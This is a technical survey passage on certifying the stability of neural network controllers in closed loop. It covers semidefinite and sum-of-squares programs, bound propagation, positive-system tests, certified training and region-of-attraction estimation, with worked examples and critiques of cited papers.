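They tested the joint program on an unstable double integrator in closed loop with a ReLU network of two 32-neuron layers. They trained the network on 6,284 states to imitate model predictive control, which chooses each command by optimising over a short future horizon. The largest square for which the LMI was feasible was $|x_1|, |x_2| \le 0.669$, while the control problem allows values up to 5. The certified ellipse lies inside this square.

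### Other solvers and tighter bounds

First-order solvers avoid the large linear system that interior-point methods solve at each iteration. A common type alternates between satisfying the linear equations and projecting a matrix onto the set of positive semidefinite matrices by setting its negative eigenvalues to zero. Each iteration takes about $n^3$ operations for an $n$-by-$n$ matrix, but the solver may need thousands of iterations to reach even modest accuracy.

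A related approach minimises the largest eigenvalue of $M$ directly, with the scale of $P$ fixed. If $q$ is the unit eigenvector for that eigenvalue, the eigenvalue's derivative with respect to a multiplier is the value of the corresponding constraint at $q$. The method therefore raises the multipliers of constraints that $q$ violates. Finding $q$ requires only products of $M$ with vectors, which the method can compute from the weight matrices without storing $M$. For two layers of 1,000 neurons, each product takes a few million operations, whereas one factorisation of $M$ takes several billion. Xu and Sivaranjani cite a solver of this kind that runs in PyTorch and TensorFlow and computes Lipschitz bounds for isolated networks.

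Low-rank methods save memory by writing the matrix in the dual program as $RR^\top$, where $R$ has only a few columns. The problem is then no longer convex, so the solver can stop at a poor solution.

Inexact solutions are acceptable if the final $M$ passes the rigorous check described earlier. A failed run is harder to interpret than one from an interior-point solver, because the method may have stopped too early.

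When loose bounds make the program infeasible, bound propagation with linear functions helps. It encloses each activation between two lines and substitutes these lines backwards until every bound is a linear function of the state. A faster solver does not help in this case because it leaves the sectors unchanged.

In the two-layer example used for interval bound propagation, $v^2_1 = \tanh(v^1_1) - \tanh(v^1_2)$. On the ranges found there, $\tanh(v^1_1) \le 0.871v^1_1 + 0.033$ and $\tanh(v^1_2) \ge 0.816v^1_2 - 0.055$. Substituting the definitions of $v^1_1$ and $v^1_2$ gives

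$$v^2_1 \le 0.278x_1 - 0.582x_2 - 0.075 \le 0.785.$$

The terms in $x_1$ partly cancel, which interval bounds cannot exploit.

| Method | Range of $v^2_1$ | Sector |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | $[-1.426,\ 1.201]$ | $[0.567, 1]$ |
| Linear bounds | $[-1.114,\ 0.785]$ | $[0.666, 1]$ |
| True range (approximate) | $[-1.04,\ 0.66]$ | $[0.69, 1]$ |

The substitution has to go all the way back to the state. Hashemi and colleagues use similar lines but start again from a box at each layer. The resulting bounds cannot be tighter than those from interval bound propagation, because that method is already exact for a single layer whose inputs vary independently in a box.

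*SDP-CROWN* (2025) adds information from an SDP relaxation to this kind of bound propagation, for inputs that vary within a ball. For a network with one neuron and a ball centred at zero, its bounds can be up to $\sqrt{n}$ times tighter than those from ordinary bound propagation, where $n$ is the number of inputs. The corners of the cube around a ball are also $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The experiments include networks with 65,000 neurons and more than two million parameters, which are too large for traditional SDP methods.

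*SDP-CROWN* verifies isolated networks and does not search for a Lyapunov function, but its bounds could narrow the sectors in a stability program. It computes bounds over a ball of inputs, which suits the task because a change of coordinates turns an ellipsoid into a ball. However, the ellipsoid is unknown before the first solve, so an engineer would have to guess one, compute the bounds, solve for $P$ and repeat.

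### A shortcut for positive systems

In a positive system, states that start non-negative remain non-negative, as chemical concentrations or stocks of goods do. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami (2024), in *Ensuring Both Positivity and Stability Using Sector-Bounded Nonlinearity*, use this property to replace the SDP with a few matrix checks. Their plant is $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, and the network receives the measurement $Cx$. All entries of $B$ and $C$ must be non-negative, and the network must have no biases.

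Because $|\tanh(v)| \le |v|$, multiplying the absolute values of all the weight matrices gives a matrix $\Gamma$ that bounds the whole network:

$$-\Gamma z \le \pi(z) \le \Gamma z \quad \text{for } z \ge 0,$$

where the inequalities hold for each entry. The loop is exponentially stable if it passes two tests:

1. $A - B\Gamma C$ has no negative entries off its diagonal. This keeps the states non-negative.
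2. All eigenvalues of $A + B\Gamma C$ have negative real parts.

The proof uses a linear Lyapunov function. Under these conditions, $\dot{x} \le (A + B\Gamma C)x$ holds entrywise, and some vector $p$ with positive entries makes every entry of $p^\top(A + B\Gamma C)$ negative. Hence $p^\top x$ decreases exponentially along every trajectory.

On a network with layers of 10, 10 and 1 neurons, the test took $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ seconds, while the quadratic-constraint method of Yin and colleagues took 0.68 seconds, about 27,000 times as long. Adding a layer barely changed the time.

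The speed comes at a high price. The bound includes the controller $u = 0$, so any plant that passes must already be stable without control. In the paper's main example, the plant's eigenvalues are about $-3.3$ and $-6.7$. The test proves that the network does not destabilise this plant, not that the plant needs it. (The matrices printed for the example do not match the stated bound $\Gamma = [2.75,\ 1.47]$, but the correct ones also pass both tests.)

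*Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems*, a 2025 follow-up by the same authors and Moh Kamalul Wafi, removes this restriction by computing separate lower and upper bounds on a limited range of inputs. It amounts to a two-stage method with bound propagation as its first stage. The plant in its example is unstable:

$$\dot{x}_1 = -7x_1 + 5x_2 + u, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = 6x_1 + x_2 + 2u.$$

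The network measures only the sum $x_1 + x_2$. A controller of slope $s$ makes the off-diagonal entries of the loop matrix $5 + s$ and $6 + 2s$, so positivity requires $s \ge -3$. The determinant is $-37 - 29s$, so stability requires $s < -1.276$. As noted earlier, the trained network meets both limits for measurements up to 12.2. The paper compares three ways to estimate the region of attraction:

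| Method | Time | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Sector bound on the whole network | 0.0005 s | $x_1 + x_2 \le 5.12$ |
| Quadratic $V$ with a sampled boundary | 5.45 s | $x^\top P x \le 32$ |
| Quadratic constraints (Yin and colleagues) | 1.03 s | A smaller ellipse |

The sector bound was about 2,000 times faster than quadratic constraints and gave a larger region. Its proof applies only to non-negative states, while the ellipse from quadratic constraints covers states of either sign.

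The largest region in the table is not fully proven. The algorithm tests the decrease of $V$ only at sampled points on the boundary. With the published $P$, the region also contains states whose measurement is about 16, but the sector holds only up to 12.2. Within that limit, the sector argument supports a level of about 18 instead of 32.

Positivity rules out many mechanical systems. For a pendulum near upright, the closed loop with a linear controller has the form $\dot\theta = \omega$, $\dot\omega = -k\theta - d\omega$. Stability requires $k > 0$, but positivity requires the off-diagonal entry $-k$ of the system matrix to be non-negative. A pendulum released at rest on one side must acquire a velocity opposite in sign to its angle to return, so no stabilising controller can pass the test in these coordinates.

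### Training a controller with its certificate

If an existing network is too expensive to verify, engineers can train a new one under the stability condition. The difficulty is that the LMI then contains products of $P$ with the unknown controller weights. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, use a change of variables that makes the condition linear again. Their training repeats three steps:

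1. Update the controller by reinforcement learning.
2. Check whether some $P$ and multipliers certify the updated controller.
3. If none do, solve further SDPs to find a nearby controller that has a certificate.

They tested this on a pendulum with the same mass and length as Yin and colleagues' but a tenth of the friction. The controller measures only the angle, so it has two state variables of its own as memory, along with 16 tanh neurons. Training minimised the squared torque. The certified network used a tenth of the squared torque of a linear controller with the same guarantee, but took longer to bring the pendulum upright.

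The network's cost was also close to that of an unconstrained network, but the unconstrained networks learned to output zero and let the pendulum fall, which uses no torque. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how much performance is lost by requiring the guarantee. The guarantee relies on a sector bound for the sine that holds only up to 180 degrees from upright, so it covers only trajectories that stay within that range.

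The clearer drawback is that the method limits the size of the network. Because the weights are now unknowns, the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of neurons, and solving for them takes on the order of $(n_p + n_\varphi)^6$ operations for $n_p$ plant states and $n_\varphi$ neurons. Going from 16 to 64 neurons multiplies this figure by about 2,400. Larger networks also trained badly. The mean cost, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.00 with 8 neurons, 0.05 with 16 and 0.27 with 32, averaged over three runs each. Shah and Cortés similarly warn that constraints of this kind may slow learning and limit what the network can express.

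Solving the SDPs less often saves time, but the cost rose from 0.02 when the condition was enforced at every iteration to 0.05 at every fifth iteration and 0.23 at every twentieth. Junnarkar and colleagues also tried a penalty on the largest eigenvalue of the LMI matrix, which requires no SDP during training. The penalty worked about as well on the pendulum, but on a second task, a cart carrying a flexible rod, the reward was only about a quarter of the certified network's.

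Recurrent equilibrium networks, introduced by Revay, Wang and Manchester, avoid both the projection and the penalty. Their neurons can feed back into each other within one time step, so the outputs solve an equation $w = \varphi(Dw + b)$. A unique solution exists if some diagonal $\Lambda \succ 0$ satisfies

$$\Lambda D + D^\top \Lambda - 2\Lambda \prec 0.$$

For a single neuron this means $D < 1$. If instead $D = 2$ and $b = 0$, the equation becomes $w = \tanh(2w)$, which has three solutions, 0 and about $\pm 0.957$. Setting $D = 1 - e^s$ satisfies the condition for every real $s$, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust $s$ without constraints. Recurrent equilibrium networks extend this idea to matrices and to the stability of the network's memory.

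That built-in certificate covers only the network. To extend it to the closed loop with a linear plant, engineers can start from a stabilising base controller and feed the network only the difference between the measured and predicted outputs. If the plant model is exact, the network's commands do not affect this difference, so a stable network cannot destabilise the loop. If the model is inexact, the commands do affect it, and the loop needs a separate robustness proof.

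## Describing the network by polynomial constraints instead

The sector $[0, 1]$ allows a ReLU neuron any output between zero and its input, although the real neuron outputs only one of those two values. If the neuron's equilibrium input is zero, tighter bounds do not narrow this sector. Polynomial constraints describe the neuron exactly. They also allow $V$ and the multipliers to be polynomials in the state and the neurons' outputs. Finding these polynomials is still an SDP, but it can be far larger than the sector program.

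### An exact description of a ReLU network

A semialgebraic set is a set defined by polynomial equations and inequalities. The graph of $w = \max(0, v)$ is one:

$$w \ge 0, \qquad w - v \ge 0, \qquad w(w - v) = 0.$$

The equation leaves two cases. If $w = 0$, the second inequality requires $v \le 0$, and if $w = v$, the first requires $v \ge 0$. These are the two branches of ReLU, and no other pair $(v, w)$ satisfies all three conditions.

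Korda writes these conditions for every neuron, replacing $v$ with the linear function of the previous layer's outputs that feeds the neuron. One more condition, the equation $x^+ = f(x, u)$, describes the plant, where $f$ can be any polynomial. The points that satisfy all the conditions are exactly the steps the closed loop can take.

A saturating motor also has an exact description, with one auxiliary variable. Let $s$ be the torque delivered for a command $u$ when the limits are $\pm 1$, and let $r$ be the amount by which $u$ exceeds the upper limit:

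$$-1 \le s \le 1, \quad r \ge 0, \quad s \ge u - r, \quad (s-1)\,r = 0, \quad (s+1)(s - u + r) = 0.$$

For $u = 3$, the only solution is $s = 1$ and $r = 2$. This description does not need a bound on the largest command, unlike the sector that described the pendulum's motor.

Korda also lets $V$ depend on the neurons' outputs $w$. Since $w$ is a function of $x$, $V$ is still a function of the state, but a much more flexible one. A quadratic function of $x$ and $w$ is a continuous, piecewise quadratic function of $x$, with one piece for each pattern of active neurons.

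Write $V'$ for the value of $V$ one step later. For global stability, Korda requires

$$V \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad V - V' \ge \|x\|^2$$

at every point of the set. Together these give $V \ge \|x\|^2$, and Lyapunov's telescoping sum shows that every trajectory converges. Since ReLU is continuous, trajectories that start close to the equilibrium also stay close to it.

A small change to the condition on $V$ accounts for disturbances. If a disturbance $d$ acts on the plant, $y$ is the output of interest, and $V$ is zero at the starting state, then $V - V' \ge \|y\|^2 - \gamma\|d\|^2$ implies that the sum of $\|y_k\|^2$ over time is at most $\gamma$ times the sum of $\|d_k\|^2$. The program can minimise $\gamma$ to find the best such bound.

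### From polynomials to a semidefinite program

Checking whether a polynomial is non-negative everywhere is hard in general, so the method asks for more. It requires the polynomial to be a sum of squares (SOS), which is never negative. A polynomial $p$ of degree $2d$ is SOS exactly when

$$p(\xi) = z(\xi)^\top Q\, z(\xi), \qquad Q \succeq 0,$$

where $z(\xi)$ lists the monomials of degree up to $d$. The matrix $Q$ is called a Gram matrix. Each coefficient of $p$ gives one linear equation in the entries of $Q$, so the search for $Q$ is an SDP.

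Take $p(x) = x^4 - x^2 + 1$ and $z = (1, x, x^2)$. The most obvious Gram matrix has $1, -1, 1$ on its diagonal and is not positive semidefinite. But the products $1 \cdot x^2$ and $x \cdot x$ are the same monomial, so we can move weight between them:

$$Q = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & -q \\ 0 & 2q - 1 & 0 \\ -q & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Every $q$ gives the same polynomial, and $Q \succeq 0$ for $\tfrac12 \le q \le 1$. With $q = 1$, the decomposition is $(1 - x^2)^2 + x^2$. In a larger problem, the solver adjusts thousands of parameters like $q$ at once.

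To prove that $p \ge 0$ only where $g_i \ge 0$ and $h_j = 0$, the method looks for an identity

$$p = \sigma_0 + \sum_i \sigma_i\, g_i + \sum_j p_j\, h_j,$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are SOS polynomials and the $p_j$ are arbitrary polynomials. On the set, every term on the right is zero or positive. This is the S-procedure with polynomials as multipliers.

Polynomial multipliers remove the restriction that a constraint must hold with equality at the equilibrium to be of any use. For the earlier system $\dot x = -x + x^3$ with $V = \tfrac12 x^2$,

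$$-\dot V = x^2 - x^4 = x^2\,(1 - x^2).$$

At the equilibrium, the expression $1 - x^2$ equals 1 but its multiplier $x^2$ is zero, and the identity proves stability on $(-1, 1)$ in one line.

Some non-negative polynomials are not SOS, such as $x^4y^2 + x^2y^4 - 3x^2y^2 + 1$, so requiring SOS instead of non-negativity can add conservatism. It adds none for polynomials of degree two. Raising the degree of the multipliers can only help the search, but it makes the program larger.

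### A loop that no polynomial in the state can certify

The following loop has one state and one ReLU neuron:

$$x^+ = -0.3x - 1.7\max(0, x).$$

The loop follows $x^+ = -2x$ for positive $x$ and $x^+ = -0.3x$ for negative $x$. A positive state doubles in size and changes sign, and the next step multiplies it by $-0.3$. From $x = 1$, the trajectory begins $1, -2, 0.6, -1.2, 0.36$. The state shrinks by 40% every two steps, so the loop is globally stable.

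No quadratic $V(x) = Px^2$ can prove this, because the step from 1 to $-2$ multiplies $V$ by four. Polynomials of higher degree also fail. Near zero, any polynomial that is zero at the origin and positive around it behaves like its lowest-degree term, $cx^{2k}$ with $c > 0$, and the step from a small positive $x$ to $-2x$ multiplies this term by $4^k$.

The argument applies to every twice continuously differentiable function whose second derivative at the origin is positive. It therefore shows that exponential stability does not guarantee the smooth function $W$ that Korda's existence theorem assumes, a question Korda left open. The loop with two gains is exponentially stable, but $W$ must fall by at least $x^2$ at every step. Near the origin, $W$ would therefore have to be approximately $W(0) + cx^2$ with $c \ge 1$, and it would rise on the step from $x$ to $-2x$.

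Now let $V$ depend on $w = \max(0, x)$:

$$V = 0.15x^2 + 0.85w^2.$$

This equals $x^2$ for positive $x$ and $0.15x^2$ for negative $x$. Its values along the trajectory above are $1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.216$ and $0.1296$, so it falls by 40% at every step.

To find the proof as a solver would, put $b = w - x$, which is non-negative and satisfies $wb = 0$. Then $x = w - b$, the next state is $x' = 0.3b - 2w$, and the neuron's next output $w'$ satisfies $w'(w' - x') = 0$. Using $wb = 0$ to drop the mixed terms gives

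$$V - V' = 0.4w^2 + 0.1365b^2 - 0.85w'^2.$$

The last term has the wrong sign. Adding $1.7\,w'(w' - x')$, which is zero, turns this into

$$V - V' = 0.4w^2 + 0.1365b^2 + 0.85w'^2 - 0.51\,bw' + 3.4\,ww'.$$

The term $3.4\,ww'$ is non-negative because both outputs are. The rest has the Gram matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.4 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1365 & -0.255 \\ 0 & -0.255 & 0.85 \end{bmatrix}$$

in the variables $(w, b, w')$. It is positive definite, since $0.1365 \times 0.85 \approx 0.116$ exceeds $0.255^2 \approx 0.065$. Nothing in this proof has a degree above two, so the gain over the usual quadratic $V$ comes entirely from letting $V$ depend on the neuron.

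### Why the inequalities have to be multiplied together

The proof fails without the term $3.4\,ww'$ because the equations $w(w - x) = 0$ and $w'(w' - x') = 0$ alone do not determine which branch of ReLU applies. They allow $x = w = 1$ followed by $x' = w' = -2$, which puts a negative input on the active branch, and on this step $V$ rises from 1 to 4. The inequality $w' \ge 0$ excludes this step, but in a program of degree two its multiplier is a constant. Adding a constant times $w'$ changes only the linear part of the expression, and the proof fails in the quadratic part.

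Korda's program, as printed, gives each inequality its own multiplier and does not multiply inequalities together. If every term is at most quadratic, as in Korda's experiments, the program has no solution for this loop. To see this, scale $V$ so that it equals $x^2$ for positive $x$ and $ax^2$ for negative $x$, up to linear terms. With $\mu$ as the multiplier of the second equation, the part of the expression in $w$ and $w'$ is

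$$(1 - 4a)\,w^2 + 2\mu\,ww' + (\mu - 1 + a)\,w'^2.$$

It is non-negative for all $w$ and $w'$ only if neither square has a negative coefficient and $\mu^2 \le (1 - 4a)(\mu - 1 + a)$. No real values of $\mu$ and $a$ satisfy these conditions.

In *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) state the program with products of inequalities, each with its own multiplier. These products include $ww' \ge 0$, so their version can find the proof above.

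Products also connect the polynomial description with the slope constraints used earlier. For two ReLU neurons with $b_i = w_i - v_i$, the pairwise slope constraint for the range $[0, 1]$ is

$$(w_i - w_j)(b_j - b_i) = w_ib_j + w_jb_i \ge 0,$$

because $w_ib_i$ and $w_jb_j$ are zero. It is the sum of two products of inequalities. The polynomial program can weight the two separately and can also use $w_iw_j \ge 0$ and $b_ib_j \ge 0$, so at degree two it is a quadratic-constraint program with a longer list of constraints. The number of products grows as quickly as the number of pairs. For 64 ReLU neurons at two successive time steps there are 256 linear inequalities, which give 32,640 products of two different ones.

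### Activations that are not polynomial

The function tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, so a semialgebraic set can only enclose its graph. The simplest enclosure that Detailleur and colleagues give combines the global sector with the limits $-1 \le w \le 1$. The limits would not help a stability proof with constant multipliers, because neither holds with equality at zero. Local sectors and slope constraints from interval bound propagation can tighten the set, but the program must still prove that $V$ decreases for every output the set allows.

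An alternative is to train the network with an activation that looks like tanh and has an exact description. Detailleur and colleagues propose

$$\hat\varphi(v) = \frac{cv}{\sqrt{1 + (cv)^2}}, \qquad c = 1.171.$$

Its description needs one auxiliary variable, $r = \sqrt{v^2 + 1/c^2}$. The equations $r^2 = v^2 + 1/c^2$ and $wr = v$ hold on the graph, and the inequality $r \ge 1/c$ selects the positive root. Their substitute for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU with the formula $\ln(1 + e^v)$, is even closer to the ReLU description. It is the positive solution of

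$$w(w - v) = c_{\mathrm{sp}}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w = \frac v2 + \sqrt{c_{\mathrm{sp}} + \frac{v^2}{4}}.$$

With $c_{\mathrm{sp}} = 0$ this is ReLU, and with $c_{\mathrm{sp}} = (\ln 2)^2$ it agrees with softplus at zero.

Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Rational Neural Network Controllers*, use a ratio of polynomials instead, which they call Rtanh:

$$w = \frac{4v}{v^2 + 4}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w(v^2 + 4) - 4v = 0.$$

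A single equation of degree three describes it, with no auxiliary variable. The two substitutes differ a good deal once the input is large.

| Input $v$ | tanh | Square-root substitute | Rtanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.505 | 0.471 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.690 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.385 |

Rtanh peaks at $v = 2$ and then falls towards zero, so a neuron with a very large input has almost no output. The square-root version keeps the shape of tanh but has slope 1.171 at zero. Putting it into a finished network with five hidden layers and no biases would multiply the gain at the equilibrium by $1.171^5 \approx 2.2$, so the network should be trained with it from the start. (The 2023 paper also offers a substitute for ReLU, $\sqrt{v^2 + 1} + v - 1$, but as printed this approaches $2v - 1$ for large inputs.)

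In one test, Newton and Papachristodoulou took a trained pendulum controller with five layers of five tanh neurons and replaced every tanh with Rtanh. Using a Lyapunov function of degree four in both cases, they certified an area of 0.94 in the plane of angle and angular velocity for tanh and 58 for Rtanh. The replacement also changes the controller, so the increase by a factor of about 60 is not due to the exact description alone. The larger certificate is valid only for a pendulum that runs the Rtanh network.

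The same paper goes on to search for a rational controller $u = p(x)/q(x)$ together with its Lyapunov function. For a plant $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, it requires

$$-\nabla V(x)^\top\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) - \big(p(x) - q(x)u\big)$$

to be SOS in $x$ and $u$. When $u = p/q$, the last bracket is zero and $-\dot V \ge 0$ remains. Fixing the bracket's multiplier at 1 keeps the problem convex.

However, the condition has a flaw at the equilibrium. $\nabla V$ is zero there, so the expression reduces to $q(0)u - p(0)$. This can be non-negative for every $u$ only if $q(0) = 0$, but the controller needs a denominator that is never zero. The paper's later version, which builds the controller from layers of rational functions, has the same conflict. A solver can meet both requirements only within its tolerance, so an engineer using such a controller should hold $p$ and $q$ fixed and certify the loop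 again.

### How large the program becomes

With $N$ variables and polynomials of degree $2d$, a full Gram matrix has $\binom{N+d}{d}$ rows, and matching coefficients gives $\binom{N+2d}{2d}$ equations. The table shows the sizes for two states and a growing number of neurons.

| Neurons | Variables $N$ | Degree $2d$ | Rows in the Gram matrix | Coefficient equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 28 |
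| 4 | 6 | 4 | 28 | 210 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 84 | 924 |
| 25 | 27 | 2 | 28 | 406 |
| 25 | 27 | 4 | 406 | 31,465 |
| 64 | 66 | 2 | 67 | 2,278 |
| 64 | 66 | 4 | 2,278 | 916,895 |

For a network the size of the pendulum controller, with 64 neurons, moving from degree two to degree four multiplies the number of equations by about 400. At degree four, an interior-point solver whose linear system has one row per equation would need 6.7 TB just to store that system. Each degree-two SOS multiplier also has its own 67-row Gram matrix.

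These counts assume that each neuron appears once. When $V$ depends on $w$ in discrete time, the program also needs the neurons' outputs at the next step. The 64-neuron loop then has 130 variables and, at degree four, nearly 13 million equations.

A nonlinear plant in discrete time also raises the degree. If $V$ has degree four and $f$ has degree three, then $V(f(x, u))$ has degree twelve, while in continuous time the product of $V$'s gradient with $f$ has degree six. With six variables, the full Gram matrix would have 924 rows in discrete time and 84 in continuous time. Introducing the next state as separate variables keeps the degree down but increases $N$.

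### Sparse polynomial optimisation

Most of the monomials in a full Gram matrix are products of neurons that no constraint links. Sparse polynomial optimisation leaves these products out. It builds a graph with one vertex per variable, connects two variables if they occur together in a constraint or in the same term of the objective, and adds edges until the graph is chordal. It then replaces each large SOS polynomial with a sum of smaller ones, each using only the variables of a single clique.

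For a neural network controller, the cliques follow the layers and all contain the state, as in the matrix splitting described earlier. For two states and five layers of five neurons, they are

$$\{x, w^1, w^2\}, \quad \{x, w^2, w^3\}, \quad \{x, w^3, w^4\}, \quad \{x, w^4, w^5\},$$

with twelve variables each. At degree four, one Gram matrix with 406 rows becomes four with 91 rows, and the number of equations falls from 31,465 to 6,290. The solver's linear system then takes about 0.3 GB of memory instead of 7.9 GB.

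Using sparsity shrinks the problem more than it does for quadratic programs, because the size of the Gram matrix grows with a power of the number of variables. Unlike at degree two, however, the sparse program can fail where the full program of the same degree succeeds, because an SOS polynomial whose terms each fit within a clique may not be a sum of SOS polynomials in the separate cliques. Products of inequalities from distant layers also add edges, which makes the reduction smaller.

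Newton and Papachristodoulou developed this approach for isolated networks in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*. Their stability paper of the same year, which uses sums of squares (SOS) for closed loops, leaves the approach to future work. The 2023 paper applies sparse SOS programs to a closed loop to bound the states that a pendulum can reach in six time steps, not to find a Lyapunov function. The bounds were very tight for the network with Rtanh.

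### Korda's large examples

The largest control loops in these papers are Korda's, with up to 50 states, several hundred neurons and 30 layers, though no single loop reached all three maximums. The times below are for the solver MOSEK on a MacBook Air with 16 GB of memory.

| States | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 1.2 s |
| 10 | 1 | 500 | 59.0 s |
| 20 | 1 | 200 | 31.8 s |
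| 30 | 1 | 200 | 59.4 s |
| 50 | 1 | 10 | 45.8 s |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 1.3 s |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 16.2 s |

The low degree made these sizes possible. Korda used a quadratic $V$ and kept every polynomial in the program at most quadratic, so the multipliers of the neurons' equations were constants. Such a program can be written as an LMI with roughly one row and a few multipliers per neuron, the same size as a sector program. A degree-four program with 500 neurons would have a Gram matrix with more than 125,000 rows.

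The times also exclude translating the polynomials for the solver, which the modelling package YALMIP does and which sometimes took longer than solving. With 20 states and 500 neurons, or 50 states and 100 neurons, the translation alone took more than two hours, so Korda reports no result. A dedicated implementation could reduce this time dramatically, according to the paper.

All the stable loops received a certificate, but they were probably easier than typical control problems. Korda generated each plant matrix $A$ with a norm below 1 and then changed coordinates, which does not affect its eigenvalues, so every plant was stable without a controller. The plants were also linear and the biases zero. The experiments show that the program can handle networks of this size, but they do not test whether it can certify a network that has to stabilise an unstable plant.

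### Nonlinear plants and higher degrees

Newton and Papachristodoulou tested much smaller networks in 2022, with nonlinear plants in continuous time and polynomials of higher degree. They used the solver SeDuMi on a four-core machine with 16 GB of memory but did not report run times.

Their first plant is a Duffing oscillator, a damped mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches:

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1 - x_2 - x_1^3 + u.$$

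The network has two layers of two ReLU neurons. With a Lyapunov function of degree four and multipliers of degree two, the program proves global stability. When the plant was instead linearised and $-x_1^3$ enclosed in a sector, stability could be verified only in a circle of radius 0.2.

The sector in that comparison describes the plant's spring force. The network's activations are ReLU in both cases, so the comparison shows the benefit of treating a polynomial plant directly but gives little evidence about how to describe the neurons. The degree of $V$ is also essential here. The energy stored in the spring contains the term $\tfrac14x_1^4$, whose rate of change, $x_1^3x_2$, cancels the contribution of the cubic force to $\dot V$. A positive definite quadratic $V$ leaves a multiple of $x_1^3x_2$ uncancelled, and this outgrows every negative term in $\dot V$ when $x_1$ is large and $x_2$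 is larger still with the opposite sign, so no such $V$ can prove global stability.

The oscillator is globally stable without a controller, so the network only has to avoid destabilising it. The network also has only four neurons, but the discrete-time version of the program was still too large to solve.

The second plant has three states and is unstable on its own:

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + x_2 - x_3, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1(x_3 + 1) - x_2, \qquad \dot x_3 = -x_1 + u.$$

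The controller has five layers of five tanh neurons. Newton and Papachristodoulou computed the neurons' bounds for a cube with sides of length six, described the activations by sector and slope constraints, and found a quadratic $V$. They estimated the true region of attraction by exhaustive search and reported that the certified region matched it well. The polynomial description represents the product $x_1x_3$ in the plant exactly.

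For the pendulum, again with a controller of 25 tanh neurons, they replaced the sine with a linear term and a sector, as Yin and colleagues had done. A Lyapunov function of degree four worked for angles up to 0.3 radians (17 degrees) and angular velocities up to 1.4 radians per second. The certified region is visibly larger than those Pauli and colleagues obtained for the linearised pendulum using Zames–Falb multipliers. The methods of Yin and colleagues and of Korda found no certificate for the same controller.

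Polynomials can also describe an uncertain plant exactly. Newton and Papachristodoulou let the length $l$ of the pendulum's rod, nominally 0.5 m, lie between 0.2 and 0.8 m. With $\delta = 1/l$, the equations of motion are polynomial in the state, the command and $\delta$, and the uncertainty becomes one more constraint, $(5 - \delta)(\delta - 1.25) \ge 0$. A quadratic $V$ then proves stability for every length in the range, though only for angles up to 0.1 radians and angular velocities up to 0.3.

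The sine needs no approximation either. The 2023 paper treats $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$ as two extra states, $s$ and $c$, with $\dot s = \dot\theta c$, $\dot c = -\dot\theta s$ and the constraint $s^2 + c^2 = 1$. The pendulum is then an exactly polynomial system with four states.

### Estimating the region of attraction

To certify only part of the state space, Korda adds the polynomial inequalities that define the region to the description of the loop. The condition $V \ge 0$ is then no longer strong enough. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* demonstrates this with the unstable loop $x^+ = 2x$ on the interval $|x| \le \tfrac12$. The function

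$$V = \tfrac15(x^2 - 4)^2$$

is never negative, and $V - V' = 4.8x^2 - 3x^4$, which exceeds $x^2$ everywhere in the interval except at zero. Both conditions hold, but $V$ has a local maximum at the equilibrium, so it decreases as the state moves away.

Earlier methods excluded such functions by using only simple candidates, such as $x^\top P x$ with $P \succ 0$. Detailleur and colleagues allow every polynomial in $x$ and $w$ whose individual terms have their minimum at the equilibrium. For a network with the neuron $w = \max(0, x_1 - 1)$, the candidates include

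$$V = x^\top P x + q\,w, \qquad q \ge 0.$$

The term $qw$ is zero near the origin and rises once $x_1$ exceeds 1, so $V$ can be steeper there without a higher degree.

The same paper defines the certified region by $\sigma(x) \le \alpha$ rather than by a level set of $V$. Here $\sigma$ is an SOS polynomial that is zero at the origin. The constraints must ensure that no trajectory leaves this region and that $V$ decreases inside it. Under these two conditions, the region is part of the region of attraction, and $V$ no longer needs a restricted form.

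The unknowns $\sigma$ and $\alpha$ multiply other unknowns, so the full problem is not convex. Detailleur and colleagues solve it in alternating steps:

1. Start with a small ellipsoid from the linearised loop.
2. Keep the shape $\sigma$ fixed and increase $\alpha$ as far as the program remains feasible.
3. Keep the relevant multipliers fixed and look for a better $\sigma$, with a constraint that the new region contains the old one.
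4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the improvement is small.

Each step starts from a valid solution, so the region never shrinks. But the result can depend on the starting ellipsoid, because the search may stop at a local optimum.

They tested the method on an unstable plant with a command limited to $\pm 1$:

$$x_1^+ = x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad x_2^+ = 1.05x_2 + 0.1\operatorname{sat}(u).$$

No controller can stabilise the system globally, because at $x_2 = 2$ even full braking gives $x_2^+ = 2.1 - 0.1 = 2$. The network has two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons, plus two neurons that reproduce the saturation, and was trained on 62,500 samples of a model predictive controller.

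The algorithm stopped after seven iterations. The final region is smaller than the set of states in which the model predictive controller can operate, but it includes some states outside that set. The paper plots how the region grew but doesn't report areas or run times, so we cannot quantify the improvement.

The polynomials in this example have degree six. Their variables are the two states and the outputs of twelve neurons at two time steps, so a full Gram matrix would have 3,654 rows and the program would have 906,192 equations. Detailleur and colleagues therefore used only some of the monomials and limited $\sigma$ to degree four in the state.

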